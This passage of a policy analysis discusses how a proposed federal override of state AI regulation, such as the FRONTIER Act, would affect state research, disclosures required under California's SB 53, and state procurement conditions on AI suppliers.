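None of these proposals would forbid a US state from doing research. A legislature could still pay for a university laboratory, have auditors examine state agencies, or test open-weight models on CalCompute if it funds the cluster. Amsterdam did not need power over AI developers to find the bias in its welfare algorithm.

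An override could take data away from the states, though. The FRONTIER Act's three areas cover much of what SB 53 requires developers to disclose. If the ban applied to existing duties as well as new ones, California could lose its incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks of unreleased models. A federal register could replace them, and might be better, but only if the federal government shared its contents with the states. Sanders wants federal agencies to share AI safety data with the states, and Congress could make such sharing a condition of any override.

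State research would also lose some of its purpose. Newsom asked for the expert report because he expected to sign a law. A governor who could not regulate developers would have less reason to pay for studies of frontier models, and Frazier's cycle of research and regulation would stop at the state level. Findings could still persuade Congress, as California's work on smog did, but a state budget committee may prefer to spend money on problems the state can fix itself.

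Research on public services would be harmed least. US states would still run schools, courts and benefits offices, and could use the findings to change how those services use AI. They could also require suppliers to share data as part of their contracts. For example, a school district could refuse to buy a chatbot unless the supplier handed over records of errors and complaints and let researchers study them. The FRONTIER Act's exception for state purchasing would probably protect that condition.
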